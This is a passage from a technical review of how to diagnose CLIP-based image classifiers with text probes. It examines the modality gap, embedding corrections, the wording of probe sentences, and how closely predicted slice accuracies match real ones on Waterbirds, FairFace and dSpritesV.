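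The other geometric premises of the proof also look weaker on inspection. One is that image embeddings average to zero once the part along the gap is removed. Zhang and colleagues support this by reporting that the 512 coordinates of the average have a mean of 0.00 and a standard deviation of 0.02. Together, coordinates of that size allow a vector of length $\sqrt{512} \times 0.02 \approx 0.45$, which is substantial next to embeddings of length one. Since 0.02 is rounded, the true length could be from about 0.34 to 0.57. For ImageNet, the standard deviation is 0.03, which gives a length of about 0.68.

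An average of that size could lead a head without constant terms to put weight along $g$. Centring the images removes this average along with the shared gap, so the premise holds by construction.

The mean gap is only roughly orthogonal to the centred image embeddings. The cosine between the gap and an embedding averages 0.00, with a standard deviation of 0.06. Two random directions in 512 dimensions would give a standard deviation of 0.044, so the gap is about as orthogonal to the images as an arbitrary direction. The gap's direction accounts for about 0.36% of the variation among images, compared with 0.20% for an average direction.

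### Where the gap comes from

Liang and colleagues traced the gap to the start of training. An untrained encoder maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, and two encoders with different random weights produce two separate cones. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* summarizes their work as finding that moving images and texts towards each other increased the loss only when the data included mismatched pairs and the temperature was low. CLIP divides similarities by the temperature before comparing them, so a low value magnifies small differences.

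Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* why training would preserve such a separation. In 50 random initialisations of CLIP, they found that images and texts formed two tight clusters, with much more distance between them than within them. When the clusters are arranged this way, the contrastive loss pushes texts on the near side of their cluster away from the images and pulls texts on the far side towards them. The first training steps therefore flatten both clusters along the line between them. Once they are flat, the push and pull along that line cancel, and later training aligns the image-text pairs only in the other directions.

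The cancellation requires every text to attract the same total weight from the images, and every image to attract the same total weight from the texts. The team's simulations came close to this balance late in training. They also count against the explanation in *Connect, Collapse, Corrupt*, which attributes the gap to dimensions that hardly vary in the untrained network. Clusters that varied equally in every dimension still ended up with a gap, and clusters confined to a single dimension ended up fully aligned.

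A gap can also form between encoders that start with identical weights and receive the same kind of data. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss* describes an experiment in which two such encoders each received a differently distorted copy of the same handwritten digit. At a temperature of 0.01, training left the centres of their embeddings 0.75 apart, and a linear classifier always identified which encoder an embedding came from. At 0.09 and above, the distance was about 0.07 and the classifier did no better than chance. CLIP's temperature starts at 0.07 and falls to 0.01 during training.

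The proposed mechanism is a shortcut. Let $a$ be an image's similarity to its own caption and $a_j$ its similarity to caption $j$ in the batch. When a wrong caption ranks first and the temperature $\tau$ is low, the loss for that image is roughly

$$\frac{\max_j a_j - a}{\tau}.$$

An encoder that can't fix the ranking can still reduce this loss by making all the similarities closer in value. The captions then form a tight cluster at some distance from the image. This argument is compatible with the one from initial clusters, since encoders that start apart can stay apart and a low temperature can separate those that start together.

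Schrodi and colleagues (2025) look for the cause of the gap in the data instead. As Chowers and colleagues describe the hypothesis, captions contain less information than images, so one caption may fit many photographs. The digit experiment shows that a gap can arise without this imbalance, but not that the imbalance has no effect. Chowers and colleagues try to rule out an effect with a small example in which two images have the same caption, and argue that the loss is lowest when all three embeddings coincide. Their derivative seems to omit one of two identical terms. With both terms included, the loss depends only on the difference between the caption's distances to the two images. It is lowest whenever those distances are equal, with or without a gap, so the example doesn't show whether the imbalance contributes to the gap.

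The imbalance explains the remainder more convincingly than it explains the shared gap. In the analysis by Chowers and colleagues, every pair ends up with exactly the same gap, and trained CLIP models are far from that state. A photograph of a gull shows its pose, the light and the exact shape of the trees, and a caption leaves most of this out. Averaging over a class removes such details, and when Zhang and colleagues average, the remainder shrinks from 0.84 to 0.30. If this is right, a better training procedure could close the shared gap and still leave probe texts with less information than the photographs they stand for.

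### Corrections and the remainder

Centring leaves the remainder of 0.84 unchanged, and so does projecting out the mean difference. The projection replaces every image and text embedding $z$ with $z - (z \cdot u)u$, where $u = \bar g / \lVert \bar g \rVert$. This makes the two averages coincide and also removes any variation along $u$, but it doesn't affect the remainder, which is by construction orthogonal to the mean gap.

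Matching mean and spread multiplies coordinate $k$ of each centred text embedding by $\sigma^{\text{img}}_k / \sigma^{\text{txt}}_k$, the ratio of the standard deviations in images and in texts. This can help if the text encoder represents some property too weakly. If forests and lakes were half as far apart in text as in photographs, for example, a head that relies on backgrounds would look less biased in a text test than it is, and doubling the coordinate that separates them would fix that. Rescaling can therefore correct a part of the remainder that follows the same rule for all sentences. It can't restore a detail that a sentence omits, and it amplifies irrelevant differences in wording in any coordinate where texts barely vary.

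Adding noise works on the head. *Connect, Collapse, Corrupt* uses it as its last step, after centring: random noise $\varepsilon$ goes into the training embeddings so that the model learns to tolerate imprecise inputs. For a linear head with a quadratic loss and noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in every coordinate,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert W(x + \varepsilon) - \tilde e_c \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert Wx - \tilde e_c \rVert^2 + \sigma^2 \lVert W \rVert_F^2.$$

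The noise thus has the same effect as the penalty on large weights in the proof, with $\lambda = \sigma^2$. Smaller weights reduce the change in score that the remainder can cause, though the sentence's embedding is no closer to the photograph's. To match a remainder of 0.84 in length, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 0.037 per coordinate. But noise changes the classifier, so a developer who wants to diagnose an existing head would be testing a different one.

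Removing several directions goes further. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on a million embeddings from each of six CLIP-like models. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an embedding as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, here about 20 per embedding. An extra loss term encouraged an image and its caption to use the same directions. The team then sorted the directions into those used by both images and texts, only by images, and only by texts. They deleted the directions used by only one modality and rebuilt the embeddings from the rest.

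To check the result, they measured how far each image and each caption was from its tenth-nearest image. After the deletion, the two distributions nearly coincided. When they only shifted the means, the distributions stayed well apart, so the mean difference doesn't account for the whole separation. Some of the deleted directions responded to poor cropping in images or to patterns of names in text. These features vary from one input to the next, so the method can remove part of the pair-specific remainder.

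The deletion has drawbacks, especially for the model most relevant here. It changed retrieval recall by at most 0.021 for five of the models but by 0.125 for CLIP ViT-B/32, the version that Zhang and colleagues used. The autoencoders also lose between 12% and 26% of the variance before anything is deleted, so a head would have to work with approximations of its usual inputs. A classifier may also depend on features that only images have. If it fails on badly cropped photographs, deleting the cropping direction hides that failure, although text inputs would not have revealed it even without the deletion.

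Retraining the encoders is another option, and its results separate the gap from the remainder quite clearly. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss* proposes a loss called xNCE. The ordinary loss compares images only with texts, while xNCE swaps some of the images and texts in a batch so that it also compares images with images and texts with texts. If the two kinds of embedding drift apart, mismatched images become more similar to each other than to their own captions, and the loss rises. The experiments fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on MS-COCO:

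| Training | Distance between averages | Mean squared distance within pairs | Remainder (calculated) | Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, low temperature | 0.88 | 1.38 | 0.78 | 51.9% |
| xNCE, 1% mixed | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 54.0% |
| xNCE, 50% mixed | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 46.3% |
| Ordinary loss, temperature 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 15.5% |

The remainder is calculated by subtracting the square of the second column from the third column, then taking the square root. This assumes that the paper's alignment score is a mean squared distance, as is usual for that measure. The value of 1.38 supports this, since the square of Zhang and colleagues' 1.18 is 1.39. If so, 1% mixing removed nearly all of the shared gap and none of the remainder. Part of the rise from 0.78 to 0.90 is an effect of scale, because embeddings keep more of their length after centring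 when their average is close to zero. The high temperature halved the remainder, but the model lost most of its zero-shot accuracy.

### What a smaller gap does to predictions

Most recent studies judge a correction by zero-shot accuracy, which can fall when the gap shrinks. In *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026) shifted the embeddings of CLIP ViT-B/32 on ten classification datasets. They moved every image embedding by $-\alpha \bar g$ and every class text embedding $t_c$ by $+\alpha \bar g$, rescaled the vectors to length one and classified the images again. They increased $\alpha$ in steps of 0.05 up to 0.5, where the average image and text embeddings coincide before rescaling. The gap shrank steadily, while accuracy rose slightly and then fell.

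The reason is a bias towards certain classes. Before rescaling, the only new term in the score that differs between classes is $\alpha b_c$, where

$$b_c = -\bar g \cdot t_c.$$

A high $b_c$ raises a class's score relative to the other classes on every image. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the rank correlation between $b_c$ and the number of images assigned to a class averaged 0.74 across the datasets. At the setting with the lowest accuracy, 33,804 correct predictions became wrong and 5,238 wrong ones became correct. On average, 67% of a dataset's new errors were images assigned to one of just five classes. When Sato and colleagues subtracted $\alpha b_c$ from the scores, predictions became less concentrated on all ten datasets, and most regained some of the lost accuracy.

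Chowers and colleagues closed the gap without losing accuracy by first removing from $\bar g$ every direction in which the class texts vary. The remainder has the same dot product with each class text, so by the formula, shifting by it doesn't favor any class. But a thousand class names will normally vary in all 512 dimensions, which leaves nothing to shift by. For such cases, they propose keeping the directions with the least variation, which loses some accuracy.

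The bias also affects zero-shot classifiers that receive probe texts. A constant gap leaves their probabilities unchanged only if $b_c$ is the same for all classes, and the results of Sato and colleagues suggest that it is not. Replacing an image with its caption adds the full $b_c$ to each class's score, twice the amount in the $\alpha = 0.5$ experiment. A tester could therefore see the classifier make errors on the caption that it would not make on the image. Subtracting $b_c$ from each class's score should fix this, although nobody seems to have tried it in a diagnosis.

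A head trained after centring avoids this bias because it fits its weights and constants to the centred images. Sato and colleagues shifted the class texts but did not otherwise change them, so their findings are no argument against centring in DrML. Their diagnostic is still useful for heads with many classes. The tester knows how many sentences were written for each class, so a few classes that collect far more predictions than their share would point to a faulty correction rather than a real weakness of the classifier.

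Evidence on robustness also applies mainly to zero-shot classifiers. Chowers and colleagues note that changing the caption template can lower a model's accuracy by more than 6%. They prove that, if the gap is orthogonal to the embeddings, random noise in the class texts changes fewer predictions when the images are closer to those texts. The noise tilts the boundary between two classes, which moves the boundary more at points farther from the texts. Experiments with several models, using 100 noise samples at each setting, confirmed this and showed no change in accuracy on clean inputs.

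They also tested changes of wording on A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures. The model chose the answer whose text, joined to the question, was most similar to the picture. For each question, they drew 500 sets of answers, replacing the correct answer with another acceptable one and the wrong answers with others from the dataset. Accuracy on these sets rose as the gap closed. But new wrong answers can make a question easier or harder, so this wasn't purely a test of rephrasing.

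None of this applies directly to a text probe of a trained head. Noise $\eta$ in a probe text changes a linear head's score by $w \cdot \eta$ wherever the text lies, because the boundary is fixed, so closing the gap can't reduce the change. Chowers and colleagues also found that rephrasing moves texts almost entirely along directions in which texts already vary, and that the average shift isn't zero. Centring cancels this average shift, provided that the tester computes the average text embedding from texts with the same template as the probe texts.

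Larger encoders don't reliably improve the match between images and texts either. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026) trained every combination of five image encoders (10 to 352 million parameters) and six text encoders (3 to 145 million) from scratch on two datasets, of about 3 and 12 million image-text pairs. For most image encoders, zero-shot performance peaked at a moderate size of text encoder and then declined. The standard combination, which has a 63-million-parameter text encoder, averaged 37.7% over 30 tasks. Replacing that text encoder with an 18-million-parameter one raised the average to 38.1%.

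The accuracy of linear heads trained on the image embeddings instead rose or levelled off as the text encoder grew. Larger text encoders also increased the distance between images and their captions, which Char and colleagues attribute to overfitting. They reversed much of the effect by penalizing the text encoder's weights more strongly.

For text-based diagnosis, this means a head's accuracy on images doesn't predict how well sentences can replace those images. A developer who chooses the model with the most accurate head might get one whose captions lie further from its images. However, Char and colleagues didn't test their heads on sentences, and their distance measure doesn't separate the shared gap, which centring would remove, from the gap that would remain. Their models were also trained on at most 12 million pairs, compared with CLIP's 400 million, so overfitting may be less of a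 problem in the models people diagnose in practice.

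## Writing the test sentences

A tester has to choose which attributes to vary and how to phrase the sentences that combine them. The attributes determine which failures the test can find. The phrasing matters because a text encoder represents some words much better than others.

### From attributes to sentences

Zhang and colleagues list the values of each attribute and write one sentence for every combination. The numbers multiply quickly:

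| Dataset | Attributes | Sentences | With 80 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 200 species × 4 places | 800 | 64,000 |
| FairFace | 7 races × 9 ages × 2 genders | 126 | 10,080 |
| dSpritesV | 3 sizes × 6 colours × 2 shapes | 36 | 2,880 |

A slice usually fixes some attributes and averages over the rest. It averages over 200 sentences for each place in Waterbirds and 18 for each race in FairFace, but only three for each coloured shape in dSpritesV, one per size. Embedding sentences takes very little compute, so the main drawback of adding an attribute is statistical. Each sentence's embedding varies in ways its attributes don't explain, so the worst of 800 single sentences probably ranks last partly by chance.

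The team tried two ways of phrasing each combination. The raw version is a list of words, such as "gull, bamboo forest." The engineered version reads like a caption, such as "a photo of a gull in the bamboo forest." CLIP was trained on captions, and the engineered version brought the predicted slice errors closer to the real ones on Waterbirds and especially on FairFace. For dSpritesV, the two versions differ only by a couple of commas.

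Some attributes have no good word. FairFace records ages in ranges, which Zhang and colleagues turned into adjectives: "little" for ages 3 to 9, "adult" for 30 to 39, "senior" for 50 to 59. But "little" also means small, and "adult" also fits everyone in the older groups. If the "adult" sentences score badly, it's unclear which faces to collect. Even plain words can mislead. When the team gave the phrase "red square" to an image generator, it drew Red Square in Moscow. A text encoder trained on captions from the internet may well make the same association.

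The sentences also differ in how directly they give the answer. Those for dSpritesV name the shape, while those for Waterbirds name a species, which the head must map to a class. An error on a rare species may only mean that the text encoder represents its name poorly. Comparing the same species in different places largely removes this problem.

The 80 templates come from CLIP's developers, who used them for ImageNet. Many describe photographs, for instance "a cropped photo of" or "a dark photo of". Others describe a tattoo, an origami figure or a character in a video game, which a classifier of bird photographs is unlikely to receive. Averaging over all 80 reduces the influence of any one wording, but it also includes descriptions of images irrelevant to the task. Keeping only the photographic templates would make sense, though Zhang and colleagues don't report testing this.

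The class prompts of a zero-shot classifier are part of the classifier, so a tester has to leave them unchanged. Goyal, Shah and Rao (2026), in *Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models for Classroom Engagement Recognition*, used CLIP to sort 1,168 classroom photographs into four levels of student engagement. Accuracy was 14.4% with bare labels, 24.7% with a rubric of typical behaviours and 67.3% with a third set of prompts about emotion and behaviour. Always choosing the most common level would have scored 54.5%, so the last figure is less impressive than it looks. But because accuracy varied so much with the prompts, a diagnosis made with one set can't be carried over to another.

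### Where the attributes come from

Zhang and colleagues used the list of attributes that each dataset's makers had recorded. They stress, fairly, that they did not cherry-pick, but the planted failures involved those same attributes, so the list was certain to include the one behind each failure.

They argue that sensible attributes for a task are easy to think of, such as weather, traffic, pedestrians and buildings for a self-driving car, or colour, material, location and size for pictures of guitars. They also claim that the correlation between text and image performance doesn't depend on which attributes the tester picks. This is hard to accept, because their own correlations differ between datasets and they concede that some attributes are difficult to put into words.

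In LaVMD, Jiang and colleagues automate the choice:

1. They ask Llama2-7B, a small language model from 2023, for image descriptions related to the task, and clean up the output.
2. A keyword-extraction program called YAKE picks candidate attributes from these descriptions.
3. Templates such as "a photo of {attribute} and {class}" turn the candidates into probe texts.

The resulting list is noisy. For the blond class in CelebA, the worst-scoring attributes included "man" and "beard", which fit the classifier's known weakness on blond men, but also "blue" and "grin". Jiang and colleagues say these may be new biases or noise. On Waterbirds, some of the attributes made no sense, and someone had to filter them out by hand.

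They compared the language model with two other sources on NICO++. One was a list of frequent words from English Wikipedia, with no connection to the task. The other was a set of keywords from captions that ClipCap, a captioning model, wrote for the training images. The scores are precision at 10:

| Number of candidates | Image captions | Language model | Wikipedia words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
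| 100 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 200 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| 400 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

To calculate this, Jiang and colleagues take the attributes that LaVMD ranks as most harmful for a class. For each one, CLIP ranks the test images of that class by how well they match the word. Precision at 10 is the share of the top ten images that really show a given context in which the classifier is weak. Each weak context gets the score of the attribute that matches it best, and the final figure is an average. (The printed formula averages over the predicted attributes instead, but the explanation in the text matches this version.)

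The measure is generous because Jiang and colleagues kept 36 attributes per class in their main experiment and counted only the best match for each context. Suppose each of the six contexts in NICO++ made up a sixth of the images, and 36 words each picked ten images at random. The best of the 36 would have an expected precision of about 0.44, slightly above the language model's score with 50 candidates. The real chance level may be lower, since Domino scored only 0.27 on this dataset. But nobody reports the chance level, and the scores are hard to interpret without it. If the cut-off of 36 also applied to the run with 50 candidates, most of them would have passed regardless of how the classifier responded to them.

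Jiang and colleagues conclude that the language model is better and more stable than the Wikipedia words. The figures give this little support. The language model does better with 200 and 400 candidates but worse with 50 and 100, and its average over the four rows is 0.52, against 0.50 for the Wikipedia words. A stronger language model might propose better attributes, but this experiment doesn't test that.

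Captions perform best in every row, but they require images, which text-based diagnosis was meant to avoid. This is often acceptable, because the images don't need labels and a developer who trained the classifier will already have them. However, captions can only mention what the images show. Every context in NICO++ appears somewhere in the training set, so the comparison favors a source that lists the contents of that set. It doesn't measure how well any source would name a context missing from the training images, which is where sentences are most useful.

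### What a list of sentences leaves out

The images in dSpritesV vary in location as well as colour, size and shape, with each shape in one of four corners. The 36 sentences don't mention location, so testing with them wouldn't detect a head that failed on every shape in the lower right corner. Including the corners would have taken 144 sentences, which are easy to write once someone thinks of varying location.

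Some properties are hard to describe even when the tester knows about them. Zhang and colleagues give texture and the orientation of objects as examples. A sentence can say that a guitar is upside down, but one saying it is tilted by 20 degrees is less likely to work, because captions rarely give angles and CLIP therefore had little chance to learn them. The researchers also warn that the encoders may embed inputs poorly if those inputs are far from anything in CLIP's training data, which is a problem because the method's main attraction is testing unusual cases.

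### Sentences that CLIP hardly tells apart

Even a well-chosen sentence is useless if the word that matters doesn't affect the text encoder's output. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) introduces MultiMon, a system that finds such cases by searching for pairs of sentences that differ in meaning but have nearly the same CLIP embedding.

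MultiMon first compares all pairs of sentences in a large collection. It keeps those with high CLIP similarity but a similarity below 0.7 under DistilRoBERTa, a text-only model that measures how close two sentences are in meaning. MS-COCO captions and SNLI, a set of sentences for language research, yielded over two million such pairs. A language model then reads the 150 pairs with the highest CLIP similarity and describes the general patterns. Finally, GPT-4 writes new pairs to fit each description, and MultiMon checks whether their CLIP similarity exceeds 0.88.

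GPT-4 found 14 patterns, and the table shows the eight that matter most for probe texts. The distance between the two embeddings is approximate because it is calculated from the mean cosine $s$, as $\sqrt{2(1-s)}$.

| Difference | Example | Mean cosine | Distance | Pairs above 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | the car is stopping / is not stopping | 0.952 | 0.31 | 100% |
| Quantifier | a bowl with many / few apples | 0.950 | 0.32 | 98.7% |
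| Presence | a landscape with / without a river | 0.933 | 0.37 | 91.5% |
| Roles | a man teaching a woman / a woman teaching a man | 0.928 | 0.38 | 91.5% |
| Position | a cat on top of / underneath a car | 0.930 | 0.37 | 89.6% |
| Number | two / four children playing soccer | 0.906 | 0.43 | 72.0% |
| Person | a man / a woman in a white shirt crossing the street | 0.875 | 0.50 | 62.2% |
| Attribute | a different colour or size | 0.823 | 0.59 | 35.3% |

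The other six patterns are differences of time, subtle differences, near-synonyms, actions, intensity and homonyms. Homonyms hardly qualify as a failure pattern, because only 1.2% of new pairs were above the threshold. Near-synonyms may not be failures, since sentences with almost the same meaning should have similar embeddings.

To set the similarity threshold, Tong and colleagues fed pairs of sentences to four image generators. Two of the researchers then labelled the pictures without knowing which method had produced each pair. At least one picture was wrong for 80% of MultiMon's pairs, compared with 20.5% of pairs from a version that skipped the search for similar embeddings. At a similarity of about 0.88, about 65% of pairs led to a wrong picture.

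If two sentences have exactly the same embedding, no head can separate them, however complex it is, because it receives the same input twice. MultiMon's pairs are close but not identical, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that another system could in principle use the small difference. For a linear head with weights $w$, the scores of two embeddings $u$ and $v$ differ by at most

$$|w \cdot u - w \cdot v| \le \lVert w \rVert \, \lVert u - v \rVert.$$

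Centring doesn't affect this limit, because it subtracts the same vector from both embeddings. With a distance of 0.31, the two scores can differ noticeably only if the head has much of its weight in the direction that separates the embeddings, and training on images doesn't ensure this. The remainder of about 0.84 between each caption and its photograph can also obscure the difference.

Sentences with high similarity can still work, though. Sentences about men and women often exceed the threshold, but the head that Zhang and colleagues trained to classify gender still got most of the FairFace sentences right. It had learned to detect gender, so it had weight in the relevant direction. A negative result is harder to interpret. If a head gives the same answer for few apples and for many, the test can't show whether the head is insensitive to the number of apples or the text encoder failed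 to preserve it.

A sentence that uses negation can test the wrong slice. "A photo of a gull with no water in view" probably gets an embedding close to that of a gull with water in view, so the head would look safe on land even though nobody has tested it there. Naming what is present, such as a bamboo forest, works better. Zhang and colleagues' sentences do this. They also avoid counts and have one main subject each, so they avoid most of the differences in the table. They do use colour and size, which CLIP represents best of those listed.

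Switching to a different text encoder doesn't necessarily help. Tong and colleagues tried 27 of their inputs on image generators that don't rely on CLIP's encoder, and about 70% still gave wrong pictures. With T5, a text-only encoder, MultiMon found eight patterns, including two that CLIP did not share. Before using any encoder for a diagnosis, a tester can check whether it places planned sentences that differ in the attribute clearly farther apart than two wordings of the same sentence. If it doesn't, the test is unlikely to reveal anything about that attribute.

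### Class names and descriptions

Probe texts usually combine a class name with a description, and CLIP gives the class name far more weight. In *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees*, Xue, Han and colleagues (2025) ran zero-shot classification with three kinds of prompt. On a dataset of pets, accuracy was 88% with class names alone and 15% with descriptions alone, such as "fluffy tails" or "blue eyes". The averages over their tests were 78.2% and 24.3%. When the model had to pick both the right name and the right description, accuracy fell to 2.3%.

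These figures probably exaggerate the weakness. Many breeds have fluffy tails, so a person who saw only the descriptions would also score well below 88%. The combined test is even harder, because several descriptions may be true of the same animal but only one counts as correct.

Xue and colleagues offer more convincing evidence from a comparison of similarity scores. They measured how much an image's similarity to a prompt fell when they replaced the prompt's description with one from another class, as in "a bird with blue wheels". The average drop over six datasets was 0.23 points, apparently with cosines multiplied by 100. Swapping the class name lowered the score by 5.91 points, about 25 times as much. On a dataset of flowers, the wrong descriptions scored slightly higher than the right ones.

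If this also holds for probe texts, "a photo of a gull in the bamboo forest" will have an embedding close to that of "a photo of a gull". The forest would then affect the prediction less than it does in a photograph, and the test would understate how heavily a head relies on backgrounds. The experiments don't show whether this happens, because they compared images with texts and didn't feed texts to a trained head. A head trained on Waterbirds puts a lot of weight on the difference between land and water, so it may respond to even a small difference between the text embeddings.

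Xue and colleagues attribute the weakness to CLIP's bias toward the overall image over local details, so sentences about beards, glasses or medical devices deserve more suspicion than sentences about places. A forest fills much more of a photograph than a beak or a collar does. The correlation of 0.68 between sentences and images on Waterbirds also suggests that the text embeddings capture the place. Xue and colleagues improve CLIP's use of local detail by matching random crops of the image with descriptions, but a tester who has no image can't use this method.

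### Combinations that no image shows

The most valuable probe texts describe combinations missing from the training set, such as a green triangle when all the training triangles were orange. Such a sentence is most informative when attributes combine by addition. Suppose the embedding of an image is a sum of one vector for each of its attributes:

$$z = u_{\text{colour}} + u_{\text{shape}}.$$

A linear head's score is then also a sum, with one contribution from the colour, one from the shape and a constant. Green adds the same amount to the score of every shape. It follows that

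$$s(\text{green triangle}) + s(\text{orange square}) = s(\text{orange triangle}) + s(\text{green square}).$$

The head trains on the two combinations on the right, the orange triangle and the green square. If it scores them 4 and −4, with positive scores meaning triangle, its scores for the two unseen combinations must add up to zero. A head that uses only shape gives the green triangle 4 and the orange square −4, while a head that uses only colour gives them −4 and 4 and gets both wrong. Both heads score the training images the same, but one sentence about a green triangle is enough to tell them apart, provided that the text embeddings add up in the same way as the image embeddings.

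*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* gives a reason to expect some of this structure in image embeddings. It considers linear classifiers that train on some combinations of attributes but recognise the attributes in all of them, and that give the same probabilities whichever suitable set of combinations they train on. The paper proves that if each attribute has two values and the classifiers are trained by gradient descent on cross-entropy, the embeddings must be sums of this kind. Changing one attribute must also move the embedding at right angles to the change for any other.

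A suitable training set contains either more than half of all combinations, or one starting combination plus every combination that differs from it in a single attribute. With two colours and two shapes, both rules require three of the four combinations. The dSpritesV training set has only two, so the theorem gives no reason to expect its head to handle green triangles correctly, although addition does make the head's mistakes predictable.

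Existing models partly meet the condition. Across the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families and three datasets, sums explained roughly 40% to 60% of the variation in image embeddings within the directions the classifiers used. The random baseline ranged from 12% to 42%. Models that fit better were also more accurate on unseen combinations. The directions for different attributes were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in an untrained encoder.

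A large part of the variation therefore depends on the particular combination of attributes and can't be predicted by adding them up, so averages are better suited than single sentences. The average effect of a forest over 200 species is mostly additive, but the effect on one species may not be. These measurements all come from images, so the additivity of sentence embeddings should be checked separately. The formalism also leaves out which attributes belong to which objects. This matters little for a sentence about one gull in one forest, but it matters for one about a red cube beside a blue sphere.

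Perfectly additive text embeddings would also have a drawback. The 800 Waterbirds sentences would be built from only 204 parts, 200 for the species and four for the places, and a linear head's score for any pair would be the sum of its parts' scores. Testing with these sentences could show that a classifier relies on forests, but not that it fails to recognize a white gull against a pale sky, because that difficulty depends on the combination of bird and background.

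## Predicting the contexts in which the classifier fails

Predicting failures takes only a short calculation once the probe texts exist. Zhang and colleagues compared the predictions with results on real images from three datasets. On Waterbirds, the predicted accuracies were within about five percentage points of the real ones. On dSpritesV, the sentences identified the two combinations that the head got almost entirely wrong, but they also suggested that it might fail on two that it classified almost perfectly.

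### From sentences to a ranking

The procedure in DrML has five steps:

1. Choose the slices and note the correct class $c$ for each.
2. Embed and centre the sentences for each slice, which gives vectors $y_1, \dots, y_m$.
3. Run the head on each vector, note the probability $p_c(y_i)$ that it puts on the correct class, and average:

$$\hat a(S) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_c(y_i).$$

4. Sort the slices from the lowest average to the highest.
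5. Merge similar slices into larger ones and average again.

Merging turns the 800 combinations of species and place in Waterbirds into four groups: waterbirds on land, waterbirds on water, landbirds on land and landbirds on water. Zhang and colleagues don't give a rule for deciding which slices are similar. They grouped slices according to the failures they had planted, but a tester who doesn't know the failures could merge slices in a way that hides them. For example, averaging by place alone, with equal weight for both types of bird, gives a predicted accuracy of 66% on land and 82% on water, and the 33% for waterbirds on land no longer shows. It seems safer to merge only slices that have the same correct class and similar scores.

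The average probability of the correct class ranks slices better than accuracy does when there are few sentences. Suppose the head assigns probabilities of 0.55, 0.52 and 0.60 to the correct class on one slice and 0.97, 0.95 and 0.99 on another. It gets three out of three right on both, but it was close to choosing the wrong class on the first slice, so it will probably misclassify some photographs from that slice.

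With one sentence per slice, a count can only be 0 or 1, so nearly all slices tie. This limits the Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). If the head gets a share $q$ of the sentences wrong and the image results contain no ties, the correlation can't exceed

$$\sqrt{3q(1 - q)},$$

even if every wrong sentence belongs to one of the worst slices. The limit is 0.87 when half the sentences are wrong but only 0.44 when 7% are, which is roughly the error rate to expect on FairFace. When Zhang and colleagues replaced counts with probabilities, the Spearman correlation between text and image results rose from 0.42 to 0.59 on Waterbirds and from 0.08 to 0.21 on FairFace.

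However, average probability can differ from accuracy. A head that assigns 0.51 to the correct class every time gets every sentence right, but its average is 0.51. In LaVMD, Jiang and colleagues count errors instead. Their score, the error gap, is the error rate on sentences that combine a class with an attribute minus the error rate for the class in general. Ties are less of a problem there because 80 templates allow 81 different error counts per slice.

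### Predictions compared with images

The table shows the slices for which Zhang and colleagues report both figures. They call the text figures predicted accuracies, but given their procedure, these are probably average probabilities.

| Dataset | Slice | Predicted from text | Accuracy on images | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 32.6% | 32.3% | +0.3 |
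| Waterbirds | Landbirds on water | 70.3% | 65.2% | +5.1 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on water | 93.1% | 95.5% | −2.4 |
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on land | 99.6% | 99.8% | −0.2 |
| FairFace | Black | 91.3% | 90.0% | +1.4 |
| FairFace | Indian | 92.7% | 94.5% | −1.8 |
| FairFace | Asian | 93.1% | 93.8% | −0.8 |
| FairFace | White | 94.3% | 96.0% | −1.7 |
| dSpritesV | Green triangles | 16.4% | 6.2% | +10.3 |
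| dSpritesV | Orange squares | 29.9% | 3.4% | +26.5 |
| dSpritesV | Pink triangles | 50.4% | 98.6% | −48.2 |
| dSpritesV | Red triangles | 56.5% | 99.5% | −43.0 |

Waterbirds is the clearest success. The head's accuracy on the sentences ranks all four groups in the right order and correctly predicts that the head fails on most waterbirds on land. The match to within 0.3 points is partly luck, though. The image accuracies are consistent with 133 waterbirds on each background, 466 landbirds on water and 467 on land, which matches the total of roughly 1,200 validation images. With 133 images, the sampling error is about eight points in either direction, so a prediction of 26% or 39% would also have been compatible with the images. For landbirds on water the sampling error is about four points, so the sentences probably slightly overestimate the head's accuracy on that group.

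In all three datasets, the predictions are too high for the worst slices and too low for the best. Averaging probabilities would produce this pattern, because a right answer given with a probability of 0.8 counts as 0.8 instead of 1, and a wrong one counts as 0.2 instead of 0. As a result, predictions from text can understate the gap between groups. On FairFace, the predicted difference between White and Black faces is 2.9 points, while the real one is 6.0.

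The FairFace result is weaker than the Waterbirds one. The sentences correctly rank Black faces last, but they rank Indian faces below Asian faces, while the images give the opposite order. With about 11,000 validation images and seven race labels, each group has around 1,500 faces, so the 0.7-point difference between Indian and Asian faces on images is within sampling error, and the image order may be the wrong one. The 4-point deficit for Black faces is too large to be chance, but it is well short of the ten points that Eyuboglu and colleagues required for an error slice in their experiments with trained models.

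The word "Indian" may add to the confusion, because a text encoder could associate it with either Native Americans or South Asians. The 6.4% share of Indian faces in the Montana training set presumably reflects the state's Native American population, whereas FairFace uses the label for people of South Asian origin.

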